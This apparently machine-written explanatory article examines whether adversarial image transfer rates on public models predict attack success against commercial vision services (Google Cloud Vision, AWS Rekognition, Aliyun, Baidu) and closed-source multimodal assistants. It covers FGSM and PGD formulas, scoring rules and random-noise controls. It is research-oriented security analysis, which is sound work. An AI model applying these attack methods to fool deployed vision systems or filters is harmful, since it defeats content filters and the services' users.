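# Do transfer rates on public image models predict success against deployed vision systems?

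## Transfer attacks, public models and deployed services

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For an image classifier, which labels pictures, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hardly visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled a bus or a dog as an ostrich.

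They also found that images made to fool one network often fooled another, even one with different layers or separate training data. This is called transfer. It matters for security because an attacker seldom has a copy of a company's model, but can download a public one, make adversarial examples on it, and try them on the company's. The model the attacker has is the surrogate model, and the model or system under attack is the target. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts transfer rates anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset.

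Researchers usually measure transfer inside a model zoo, a public collection of pretrained models. But people worry about attacks on deployed systems, which are vision models in real use with their own preprocessing, thresholds and surrounding software. How well a transfer rate from the zoo predicts success against a deployed system is an empirical question, and the answer depends on exactly what the rate measures.

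Even the 2013 results need to be read against a noise control, the failure rate under random noise of the same size, which separates an attack's success from a target's general fragility. Szegedy and colleagues worked partly with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Adversarial images made on one small network produced a 20.3% error rate in another, while random noise of a somewhat larger size caused no errors, so the attack was clearly responsible. For one heavily constrained linear classifier, a different set of adversarial images produced a 22.7% error rate. But noise produced 18.3%, and the classifier already got 21.2% of its unaltered training images wrong, so hardly any of the 22.7% is transfer.

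### Making an adversarial image

The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change the picture. The most common budget caps the change to each pixel value separately (the L-infinity norm). On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 16. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker, which is much harder when the attacker cannot inspect the model.

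Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest method still in use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and ε the budget. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every pixel by the full budget.

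Suppose a classifier takes a three-pixel image, computes the score 0.03·p₁ − 0.05·p₂ + 0.01·p₃ − 1.6, and returns "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image shows a cat, so the loss rises as the score falls, and the loss gradient for each pixel has the opposite sign to that pixel's weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 60 | 200 | 1.00 | cat |
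| Sign of the loss gradient | − | + | − | | |
| After FGSM with a budget of 16 | 104 | 76 | 184 | −0.44 | dog |
| All three pixels darker by 16 | 104 | 44 | 184 | 1.16 | cat |

The last row uses the same amount of change without the gradient, and the effects of the pixels largely cancel. With FGSM they add up to 16 × (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 1.44. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If each of an image's n values changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score can change by ε·m·n, which grows with the size of the image even when ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

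A second classifier, with weights 0.02, −0.06 and −0.01, also gives the original picture a score of 1.00. Its weight for the third pixel has the opposite sign to the first classifier's, so the change to that pixel raises the score, but the altered picture still scores 1.12 lower overall and the label flips. If the second classifier had given the original a score of 2.00, it would still have labelled the altered picture a cat. Transfer in this toy case depends on how closely the two models' gradients agree and how far the original's score on the target model is from the decision threshold.

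Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is a step smaller than the budget and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. The first pixel above may go no lower than 104; if a step takes it to 103, the projection puts it back. On the three-pixel classifier PGD gains nothing over FGSM, because the gradient of a straight-line score always has the same signs. In a deep network the signs change as the image moves, and PGD can follow them. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points within the budget and found that the runs ended at similar losses, which led them to treat it as about the strongest attack that gradients alone can give. That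 is a finding about the model whose gradients the attacker uses. It carries no promise about any other model.

### The standard laboratory test

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under one protocol that follows common practice. They took 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, the large public set of labelled photographs on which most public classifiers train, and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. They made the adversarial examples on one surrogate, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, using ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. They then tested the images on seven other ordinary public models and five defences. The untargeted success rate is the share of adversarial images that a model mislabels.

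A few of their untargeted results, in percent, show how much a single rate can leave out. I-FGSM applies FGSM repeatedly, starting from the original image. VMI-FGSM and RAP are later refinements meant to transfer better. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby images, and RAP looks for altered images that stay adversarial when disturbed further.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
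|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |
| RAP | 99.9 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23.8 |

Repeating the step doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other model in the table. Rates are also much lower on ViT, a vision transformer, than on the three convolutional networks beside it. RAP beats VMI-FGSM by 17 points on VGG-16 but loses to it by 8 on ViT. Both success rates and the ranking of attacks therefore vary even among public models.

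These models nonetheless have a great deal in common:

- They learned from the same ImageNet photographs, or largely the same ones.
- They choose among the same 1,000 labels, so anyone can tell a wrong answer by comparing two numbers.
- They receive the image at the same size, with no unknown resizing or compression on the way.
- Many belong to the same architecture family. Half of the eight ordinary models in this test are convolutional networks, including the surrogate.

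A cloud service may differ in all these respects. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, where they test four such services.

### Three kinds of commercial target

Researchers use "commercial" or "real-world" to describe very different targets. Some services let a customer upload labelled images, automatically train a classifier on them, and then use it to label new images the customer sends. A researcher who attacks such a classifier cannot see inside it, but knows its training data and full list of labels because they supplied both.

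A ready-made service comes already trained on the provider's data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) notes that such services are easily confused with those that train on the user's data. Google's Cloud Prediction API trained on whatever the user uploaded, while its Cloud Vision API works "out-of-the-box". For each picture, Cloud Vision returns a varying number of labels from a set that Google does not publish, with confidence scores that do not sum to one. Before counting successes, a tester has to draw up a label mapping, a table of which of the service's labels count as correct for each ImageNet class.

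In a finished product, the model is one of several components, and an image that fools one component may still fail against the whole. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a filter that looks for explicit images and also reads any text in them, and of face recognition behind a check that the face belongs to a live person. Jia and colleagues had such systems in mind, but they tested four functions of Google Cloud Vision one at a time, on different sets of images, so their results are evidence about a ready-made service rather than a finished product.

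### The first attacks on hosted models

The best-known early numbers come from customer-trained services. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that offered automated deep learning, and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. To build a surrogate, they labeled 150 digits outside MetaMind's training set by querying the hosted model, then trained a small network on those labels. For six rounds, they shifted each digit in the direction that most changed their network's output, queried the hosted model for new labels, and retrained. The surrogate reached only 81.20% accuracy on MNIST, yet FGSM images made on it fooled the hosted model 84.24% of the time. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%.

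*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the method to Amazon's and Google's training services, again with MNIST. The researchers queried each model 800 times to train a logistic regression surrogate (a simple linear classifier). Images made on the surrogate fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. The 2017 conference version of the MetaMind paper repeats these figures, and later writers often cite them as proof that commercial systems are vulnerable to transfer attacks.

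The attacks did work. They changed pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Szegedy and colleagues had found that random noise of about that strength caused error rates of only 3 to 23% in their own MNIST classifiers. But a change of 0.3 is nearly five times the 16/255 allowed in the ImageNet test, and is tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable. According to its documentation, Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, and it got 8% of clean digits wrong.

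The surrogates were trained to mimic their targets. With a neural network as the surrogate, the transfer rate against Google's model rose from 84.50% after 800 queries to 97.17% after 6,400. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, explains that an attacker who trains a model independently depends partly on luck for transfer, while one who trains it to mimic the target can raise the rate with more effort. A public ImageNet model is not trained on the target's answers, so Papernot's results don't indicate how well it would work as a surrogate.

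Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, came much closer to that case. Their target was Clarifai, a ready-made image-labelling service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. They used zero-query transfer, meaning the attack used no responses from the target before the scored attempt. They picked 100 ImageNet images that five public models all classified correctly, and made adversarial versions using either VGG-16 alone or an ensemble of four of the models. Each method produced 100 untargeted and 100 targeted images.

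Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai, though the paper gives no exact rate. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted images from VGG-16 and 76% of those from the ensemble. Liu and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful when Clarifai's labels were close in meaning to the target, a measure they call subjective. For example, they counted a pug image targeted at "sea lion" that Clarifai labeled "sea seal" and "ocean". By this measure, 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images succeeded. Ilyas and colleagues later compared the 18% with their own query-based attack, which produced the chosen label 94% of the time with similarly limited feedback. However, they measured that rate on a public ImageNet model, and the attack needed a median of almost 50,000 queries per image.

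### Level and ranking

Liu and colleagues had also scored the same targeted images on public models, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Where the images were made | Chosen label on public models not used to make them | Near the chosen label on Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four models | 38% | 18% |

The ensemble's success rate fell by more than half on Clarifai, even though the scoring there was looser. With 100 images, sampling error gives a range of roughly 28 to 48% for the first rate and 11 to 27% for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The public-model results correctly showed that the ensemble attack was the better of the two, but 38% was a badly wrong forecast of its success rate on Clarifai.

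That success is modest, because a random guess would put two attacks in the right order half the time. The ensemble images were also more distorted, by about 31 pixel levels on average (as a root mean square) against 24, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger perturbation. Both figures are higher than a budget of 16/255 allows.

Later work on Google Cloud Vision gives mixed evidence on whether attack rankings carry over from public models. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found the service much harder to fool with targeted images than the public models it had tested, but its new method still outperformed older attacks there. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of two established attacks depended on the surrogate model. With images made on VGG-16, MI-FGSM and DIM performed about equally well, reducing the service's labelling accuracy to 41% and 39% respectively.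 With images made on ResNet-152, MI-FGSM was stronger, reducing accuracy to 37%, compared with 49% for DIM. The test used only 100 images, so this gap is suggestive at most, but it is a reason not to assume that rankings always carry over.

Whether public models predict how often an attack will succeed against a deployed system is a separate question from whether they predict which attacks will succeed most. If every attack succeeded exactly half as often against a service as it did on public models, the ranking of attacks would carry over perfectly, but every predicted success rate would be twice the true one. A company deciding how exposed its service is needs accurate success rates, while a tester choosing which few attacks to run within an agreed number of queries can manage with the ranking.

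## Deciding when a deployed service has been fooled

A labelling service returns a list of labels, so a tester can mistake a correct answer for an error. Mao and colleagues sent an unaltered picture of a baseball to AWS Rekognition, Amazon's labelling service, which returned Sports with 91.7% confidence, Sphere with 86.7% and Baseball with 78.9%. All three labels are right, but a tester who checked only whether the top label was "baseball" would record an error even without an attack.

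It is hard to tell whether a service has been fooled, for two reasons. First, several labels can be correct at once. In the slides for a talk on their study, Mao and colleagues give the example of a picture from the ImageNet class "keyboard" that a service labels as a cat (91%), a computer keyboard (89%) and a computer monitor (80%). Second, the service's labels don't match ImageNet's. They may be narrower ("gun" for a weapon), broader ("sports" for a baseball) or in another language. Some are so broad that they could never reveal an attack. AWS labelled a handwritten zero as Text, Number and Symbol, and it could give the same three labels to a six.

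A tester therefore needs a scoring rule to calculate a success rate. Researchers have used several rules, which can give different results for the same response.

### Top label changed

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counted Google Cloud Vision as fooled whenever its top label for the altered image differed from its top label for the original. This rule needs no label mapping and no judgment about which answers are correct. It also makes the service's accuracy on clean images 100% by definition, because it treats the original answer as correct.

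Counting an attack as successful whenever the top label changes is unreliable, because the top few scores are often very close. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) print the service's full response to a picture of a gazelle, which begins with Mammal at 92%, Gazelle at 91% and Vertebrate at 90%. When they added noise to the picture, filtered it out and submitted the result, the service returned almost the same list, but Wildlife rose from 87% to 88% and Springbok fell from 87% to 86%. A shift of that size could put Gazelle level with Mammal, and a slightly larger one would swap them. The rule would then record a successful attack, even though Gazelle is the better label.

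Even on public models, where a changed label is the standard test of success, many successes are mild. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between seven public models under a large perturbation budget of 38/255. The target model put about 71% of them in one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the unaltered image. Of those made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, about 85% were labelled as another member of that group. The group covers 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a wrong label picked at random would fall inside it only about 13% of the time.

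An attack that changes the predicted label from one breed of terrier to another counts as a success on ImageNet, but not against a service that labels both the original and altered images "Dog". The success rate can therefore be lower against the service than on the public model simply because the service's labels are coarser, even if both models are equally easy to disturb.

### Correct label missing

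Mao and colleagues wanted a rule that allowed for several correct answers, and they defined it formally. A service's response P is a set of pairs (l, s), where l is a label and s its confidence score. For each ImageNet class c, the label mapping M(c) lists the service's labels that count as correct. With a confidence threshold σ,

c matches P ⇔ P contains a pair (l, s) with s > σ and l in M(c).

Suppose that the original image belongs to class c₀ and that the surrogate assigns the altered image to class c₁. The service has *misclassified* the altered image if c₀ does not match P. The image is *matched* if c₁ does match P, which means that the service has made the same mistake as the surrogate. Then

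misclassification rate = misclassified images ÷ adversarial images sent

matching rate = matched images ÷ adversarial images sent

The two rates can overlap because a response may contain labels for both classes. If a service returns "Baseball" and "Golf Ball" for an altered image of a baseball, it has matched the surrogate's mistake without misclassifying the image.

Mao and colleagues measured each service's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images at a range of confidence thresholds. They wanted to discard as many low-confidence labels as possible without losing much accuracy, so they chose 50% for AWS and Google, which give mostly high scores, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give low scores to many of their labels.

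Raising the threshold can only remove labels from consideration, so the misclassification rate can only rise or stay the same, and the matching rate can only fall or stay the same. If "Baseball" were the only label in the mapping, AWS's response to the unaltered baseball would be correct at a threshold of 50% and wrong at 80%. A 50% threshold also counts a drop in the correct label's confidence from 51% to 49% as a successful attack, and a drop from 99% to 51% as a failed one. Mao and colleagues warn that anyone testing other classes should search for thresholds again, and they discourage ranking the services by their results.

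### Making the label mapping

The researchers made the mapping by hand. For each class and service, they read the labels the service had returned for the original images and picked out the relevant ones. The slides show parts of two entries. The accepted labels for "baseball" include Baseball, Baseball Bat, Baseball Glove, Team Sport and Athlete, and those for "engine" include Engine, Motor, Motorcycle, Car, Race Car and Van. A service that returns only "Van" for a picture of an engine therefore counts as correct.

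In an appendix, Mao and colleagues explain how a bad mapping biases the results. If the mapping leaves out acceptable labels, some correct answers are counted as errors, so the measured misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If it includes labels that are too broad, the misclassification rate is too low and the matching rate too high. They believe they missed very few acceptable labels, but they admit that some of their mappings are too broad, such as "sports" for baseball, and call this "potentially destructive" to the evaluation.

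They conclude that the harm is probably small, because their matching rates are low and most of their misclassification rates are clearly above zero. This argument is only half convincing. A low matching rate does limit the damage. If the measured rate is 5%, broad labels can have inflated it by at most five points. For misclassification, the bias hides successes, so a clearly positive rate is good evidence that some attacks worked, but it doesn't show how many successes the broad labels hid. The mapping is therefore adequate for showing that attacks transfer to these services, but less reliable for estimating how often they do.

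A mapping built from a service's responses to clean images can also cause correct answers to be counted as errors. This happens when the service gives a correct but unusual label only after the image has been altered, so the label isn't in the mapping. A second person could catch most such cases by reviewing the new labels without knowing which attack produced them.

### Target label present

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, counted a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision as successful if the target class appeared anywhere in the service's list of labels, and an untargeted attack as successful if the true class was missing from the whole list. For both, they treated labels with similar meanings as the same class, so they had to judge which meanings were similar, as Liu and colleagues did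 on Clarifai.

The untargeted rule is demanding, since an attack fails if the service returns a correct label even with a low score. The targeted rule is lenient, since an attack succeeds if the service returns the target label even with a low score. Even so, the paper's own method succeeded in 86.6% of untargeted attempts and only 48.6% of targeted ones. The rules alone do not account for the gap, because the two kinds of attack also used different altered images. But a report that gave either number as "the success rate on Google Cloud Vision" would mislead any reader who assumed the other kind of attack.

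Mao and colleagues' matching rate is a similar but slightly different measure. They took the target to be whatever class the surrogate assigned to the altered image, even in untargeted attacks, where nobody had chosen a class in advance. A high matching rate means that the two models make the same mistakes, but an attacker may still be unable to obtain the label they want.

### Free-text answers

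Multimodal assistants, which are chatbots that accept pictures, answer in sentences, so there is no list of labels to check. Researchers now commonly ask a second language model to act as judge. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used this method for targeted attacks on commercial assistants. They altered a source image so that the assistant would describe it as if it were some other, target image. The scoring then went as follows:

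1. The assistant described the altered image in no more than 25 words.
2. It described the target image under the same instruction.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored how similar the two descriptions were in meaning.
4. The attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5.

The cut-off works like a confidence threshold and has the same drawback, because it treats a score of 0.49 the same as a score of zero. The researchers therefore also report the average similarity, which can rank attacks differently. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older attack called M-Attack-v2 had a slightly higher success rate than a rival, MPCAttack (63.0% against 62.1%), but a slightly lower average similarity (0.511 against 0.514). These differences are too small to matter in themselves, but they show that the choice of measure can decide which of two closely matched attacks ranks higher.

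The judge model receives only the two descriptions and scores how closely the altered image's description matches the target's. There is no separate check that the original subject has disappeared, so a description that mentions both the original subject and the target might pass or fail, depending on how the judge weighs the overlap. The judge can also be wrong, and a later study that uses a different judge model may score the same descriptions differently.

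Two of the weakest attacks in the same study, COA and AnyAttack, scored below 1% on all six commercial assistants in the main comparison, which used 1,000 image pairs for each assistant. So the judge seldom passes descriptions of unrelated pictures. These scores don't show how often it errs on near misses, such as a dog of the wrong breed. To find out, a tester would need people to rate a sample of those.

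### One response under eight rules

Suppose an attacker alters the baseball picture until the surrogate gives it the label the attacker wants, "golf ball". AWS returned the scores below for the original picture, but the scores for the altered one are invented.

| Label | Original picture | Altered picture (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 91.7% | 84.0% |
| Sphere | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| Golf Ball | not returned | 61.0% |
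| Baseball | 78.9% | 46.0% |

Suppose also that an assistant describes the altered picture as "a white ball with red stitching on short grass" and a picture of a golf ball as "a golf ball on short grass beside a hole", and that a judge gives the two descriptions a similarity of 0.4. The descriptions and score are invented too.

| Scoring rule | What decides it | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|
| Top label changed | Sports gave way to Sphere | Yes |
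| No correct label above 50%, where only Baseball, Baseball Bat and Baseball Glove are correct | Baseball is at 46% | Yes |
| The same, with Sports added to the correct labels | Sports is at 84% | No |
| No correct label above 10%, without Sports | Baseball is at 46% | No |
| True class missing from the whole list | Baseball is still there | No |
| Every label unrelated to the original | Sports, Sphere and Baseball remain | No |
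| Target label above 50% | Golf Ball is at 61% | Yes |
| Judged similarity to the target of at least 0.5 | The score is 0.4 | No |

If the service gave this response to every image in a test, the same attack would have a success rate of 100% under three of the rules and 0% under the other five.

There is also no fixed factor for converting one rate into another, because each rule counts some successes that the other misses, and how often that happens depends on the service and the images. Suppose the service had instead answered Sports 90%, Sphere 85% and Egg 60%. The top-label rule would record a failure because the top label is the same as before, but the rule that looks for the true class would record a success because Baseball is no longer listed.

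The best rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded depends on how the service's customer uses the labels. An app that shows people only the top label fails when that label becomes wrong. A content filter that blocks any picture scoring above 50% for "weapon" fails when every weapon label drops below 50%, regardless of the other labels. A photo search may still find the picture if the correct label remains at 15%. Mao and colleagues defend their thresholds partly by arguing that customers who want a few reliable labels would probably set similar ones. It is safest to keep the full responses behind a published result so that others can rescore them under the rule they need.

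### The noise control

Even with a sensible rule for what counts as fooling the service, a success rate needs a random-noise control, because almost any perturbation will sometimes succeed against a service that handles grainy images poorly.

Google Cloud Vision had this weakness in April 2017. Hosseini and colleagues replaced randomly chosen colour values with the minimum or maximum possible value, increasing the proportion replaced in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. For 100 ImageNet images, they needed to replace 14.25% of the values on average and never more than 35%. They achieved a 100% success rate under the strictest untargeted rule in the table above without using a surrogate or gradients.

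This noise was much heavier than a normal attack's, though people could still recognise the objects. Replacing 14.25% of the values in this way changes a picture by a root mean square of at least 48 pixel levels, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows at most 16. The experiment proves that the service was fragile, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical transfer rate comes from that fragility.

Mao and colleagues used changes closer to the usual size. They moved every colour value in an image up or down by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the direction at random for each value. If the surrogate still answered correctly, they drew a new pattern, up to 1,000 times. Then they sent the images to the four services.

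| Service | Misclassified after random noise |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 36.7% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud) | 25.4% |
| AWS Rekognition | 16.5% |

On every service, these figures exceed the average for the study's ordinary attacks, which ranged from 6.4% on Aliyun to 23.2% on Google, partly because many of those attacks made smaller changes. Mao and colleagues ran the experiment to test whether transfer depends more on the total amount of change to an image (the L2 norm) than on the largest change to any one value. Changing every value by the maximum allowed, 0.1, gives the largest possible total.

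The experiment has three limitations as a noise control. The most important is that the researchers kept only noise patterns that fooled the surrogate. Suppose only one random pattern in 200 makes the surrogate misclassify an image. In 1,000 draws, the researchers would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one such pattern, but it would be far from typical. If patterns that fool the surrogate are also more likely to fool the services, the four figures include some real transfer, and the procedure is closer to a crude trial-and-error attack than to pure noise. Unfiltered noise of the same size might well score lower. Measuring the difference would require sending the services the first pattern drawn for each image, whether or not it fooled the surrogate.

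The noise was also stronger than in most transfer studies. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 pixel levels, about 60% more than the common limit of 16. Mao and colleagues chose 0.1 as roughly the most noise they could add while keeping the picture natural, and acknowledge that some faint patterns were visible. Subtracting 39.1% from a success rate measured on Google at 16/255 would therefore be a mistake.

Finally, a service gets some clean images wrong, and the misclassification rate includes those errors because it counts all the images sent. Mao and colleagues measured clean accuracy when they chose their thresholds. Interpreting the noise figures requires the clean error on the same 200 original images, under the same mapping and threshold. Zhu and colleagues started with 500 images that Google had labelled correctly, which removes clean errors from the count but not errors caused by noise.

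A proper control requires sending the service three versions of each picture: unaltered, with random noise, and with the adversarial perturbation. Suppose that in a test of 100 pictures the service gets 10 wrong unaltered, 30 wrong with noise and 45 wrong under attack. The attack's success rate is 45%, but that is only 15 percentage points above the error rate with noise. Because the service may get different pictures wrong in each condition, the tester should also compare the results picture by picture. In this example, the service must have got at least 15 pictures right with noise but wrong under attack.

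The noise has to match the size of the change the attack actually made, which may be less than the budget allowed. For FGSM, noise that moves each value by the full budget in a random direction is an exact counterpart. Other attacks change many values by less, so noise at the full budget would be stronger than the attack and make the attack look less effective than it is. One simple solution is to randomly flip the sign of each change in the attack's own perturbation, which keeps every change the same size but destroys the pattern. Values near black or white need care because the file format may cut the flipped change short.

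### When a study has no noise control

Many published tests on services report no noise rate. Their results still show that the services got the altered images wrong as often as stated, under the stated rule. That may be enough for a company that only needs to know whether such images get past its filter. But readers can't conclude that the failures came from transfer, because a 40% success rate could be due almost entirely to transfer on one service and to fragility on another.

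Zhao and colleagues found that plain PGD, the weakest attack they tried on Google Cloud Vision, changed the top label of 55 out of 100 images. They report no random-noise baseline alongside this result, and they count any change of order at the top of the list as a success, so noise alone could account for a small part of the 55 or for most of it. A comparison between two attacks is easier to interpret because both benefit from the service's fragility. If both changed the images by the same total amount and one still succeeded much more often, its pattern must have an effect that random noise does not. Giving both attacks the same budget does not guarantee equal changes, since one may use more of the budget than the other.

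A random-noise control matters less for targeted attacks. Noise can easily remove a correct label, but it will seldom produce a chosen one when the service has thousands of labels. The near-zero scores of the weakest attacks on multimodal assistants are consistent with this. The exception is a test with few classes and broad label mappings. If "Car" counts as a correct answer for "engine", an attack targeting "engine" will count as a success on any picture with a car in the background, so the tester should check how often the target label already appears for the unaltered images.

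## Checking laboratory rules against four cloud services

Tests on public models had produced several rules of thumb about which attacks and surrogates transfer best, but nobody had checked them systematically on commercial services. Mao and colleagues did so on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun and Baidu Cloud, and presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Their figures describe the four services as they were then.

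### The design

The researchers took 20 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes, which gave them 200 originals, and trained surrogates to tell the ten classes apart. Most of the surrogates were ResNets, which differed in three ways:

- Depth: 18, 34 or 50 layers.
- Pretraining: either a public model that had already learned from all of ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained, or a network trained from scratch.
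- Training data: plain pictures, randomly rotated and recoloured pictures (data augmentation), or pictures mixed with adversarial examples (adversarial training).

Nine attacks on each of the 18 ResNets give 162 settings, and the same attacks on a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3 bring the total to 180. Each setting produced an altered copy of all 200 original images, so each service received 36,000 adversarial images. The researchers also ran the test on face photographs with the three services that predict gender. In that test, FGSM did best and pretraining raised both measured error rates.

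The researchers analysed the ResNet results with a regression, which predicts a success rate by starting with a base figure for the service, then adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for the attack, pretraining and other factors. The regression was hierarchical: they began with the services alone and added the other factors in stages. At each stage they recorded R², the share of the variance in success rates that the model accounts for. Because they tested every attack with every ResNet on every service, 648 combinations in all, the points for each factor are essentially differences between averages.

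### The service mattered most

When the model includes only the services, the base figures are each service's averages for misclassification and matching over all 162 settings. Misclassification means the service returned no acceptable label, and matching means it repeated the surrogate's mistake.

| Service | Average misclassification rate | Average matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
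| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The service that received the images accounts for about 64% of the variance in misclassification. Adding pretraining and training data raises that to 66%, and adding the attack raises it to 90%, while depth contributes almost nothing.

A single success rate for "commercial services" would describe the individual services poorly. The average over the four is 14.0%, which is 9 points too low for Google and nearly 8 points too high for Aliyun. The averages and R² values imply that a single setting's rate typically lay about 9 points from the overall average, 5.5 points from its own service's average, and 3 points from a prediction that used both the service and the attack. A forecast can therefore be fairly good once somebody has measured the service, but nobody can work out an untested service's average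 rate from the details of the attack and surrogate alone.

The 64% depends on these four services and settings. It also partly reflects differences in scoring, because Mao and colleagues used a separate label mapping for each service and two different confidence thresholds. The misclassification and matching rates rank the services differently, so neither can substitute for the other. Baidu had the second-highest misclassification rate and the lowest matching rate, while Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate and nearly the highest matching rate. The services had similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, so accuracy would not have predicted these differences.

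Rankings look more promising, since they seem to carry over from one service to another. The regression assumes that an attack has the same effect on every service, yet it accounts for 90% of the variance once it includes both attack and service. An attack that did much better than another on one service must therefore usually have done better on the rest, although closely matched attacks could still change places. This doesn't show whether rankings also carry over from public models, but the laboratory rules partly test that.

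### One step or many

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models. For untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred at least as well as its repeated version, I-FGSM, and both transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW2), which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Among the repeated attacks, those with fewer steps transferred better.

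The table combines Mao and colleagues' regression points with the overall averages to give each attack's average over the four services and 18 ResNets.

| Attack | Method | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | One step towards the class the surrogate finds least likely | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| FGSM | One step away from the correct class | 21.2% | 8.8% |
| PGD | FGSM in ten smaller steps | 14.2% | 8.7% |
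| LLC | Step-LLC in smaller steps | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| RFGSM | A random change, then one gradient step | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| UAP | One pattern for every picture | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| CW2 | Smallest change that gives a chosen label | 9.2% | 4.1% |
| BLB | An older method with the same aim as CW2 | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| DeepFool | Smallest change that gives any wrong label | 8.9% | 8.2% |

The rule held for misclassification, where FGSM beat PGD by 7 points and Step-LLC beat LLC by nearly 8. It did not hold for matching, where FGSM and PGD tied. RFGSM, which also takes only one gradient step, did no better than PGD.

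Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original picture is the most transferable information a surrogate provides, and they advise companies to try FGSM first when testing a service. That advice is now outdated. They ran PGD without its usual random start, which makes it practically the same as I-FGSM, the simplest way to repeat FGSM's single step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM averages 28.7% on the twelve public models other than the surrogate and I-FGSM averages 21.7%, again a gap of 7 points. But MI-FGSM, a simple improvement on I-FGSM that makes each step follow a running average of the gradients so far, beats both at 33.1%.

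### Chosen labels

Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 0 to 4% between pairs of public models and concluded that targeted images made on a single surrogate "almost never transfer" with their chosen label. Mao and colleagues found that the labels returned by all four services matched the target at rates significantly above zero, and took this as evidence that targeted attacks can work in practice. They call the earlier conclusion partly confirmed.

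Their evidence against it is weak. Most of the settings were untargeted, so a match did not mean that an attacker had obtained a chosen label. BLB and CW2, the two targeted attacks, matched about 4% of the time, the top of Liu and colleagues' range. The task was also easier, because these surrogates had only ten classes, whereas Liu and colleagues chose target labels far in meaning from the true one out of 1,000 classes.

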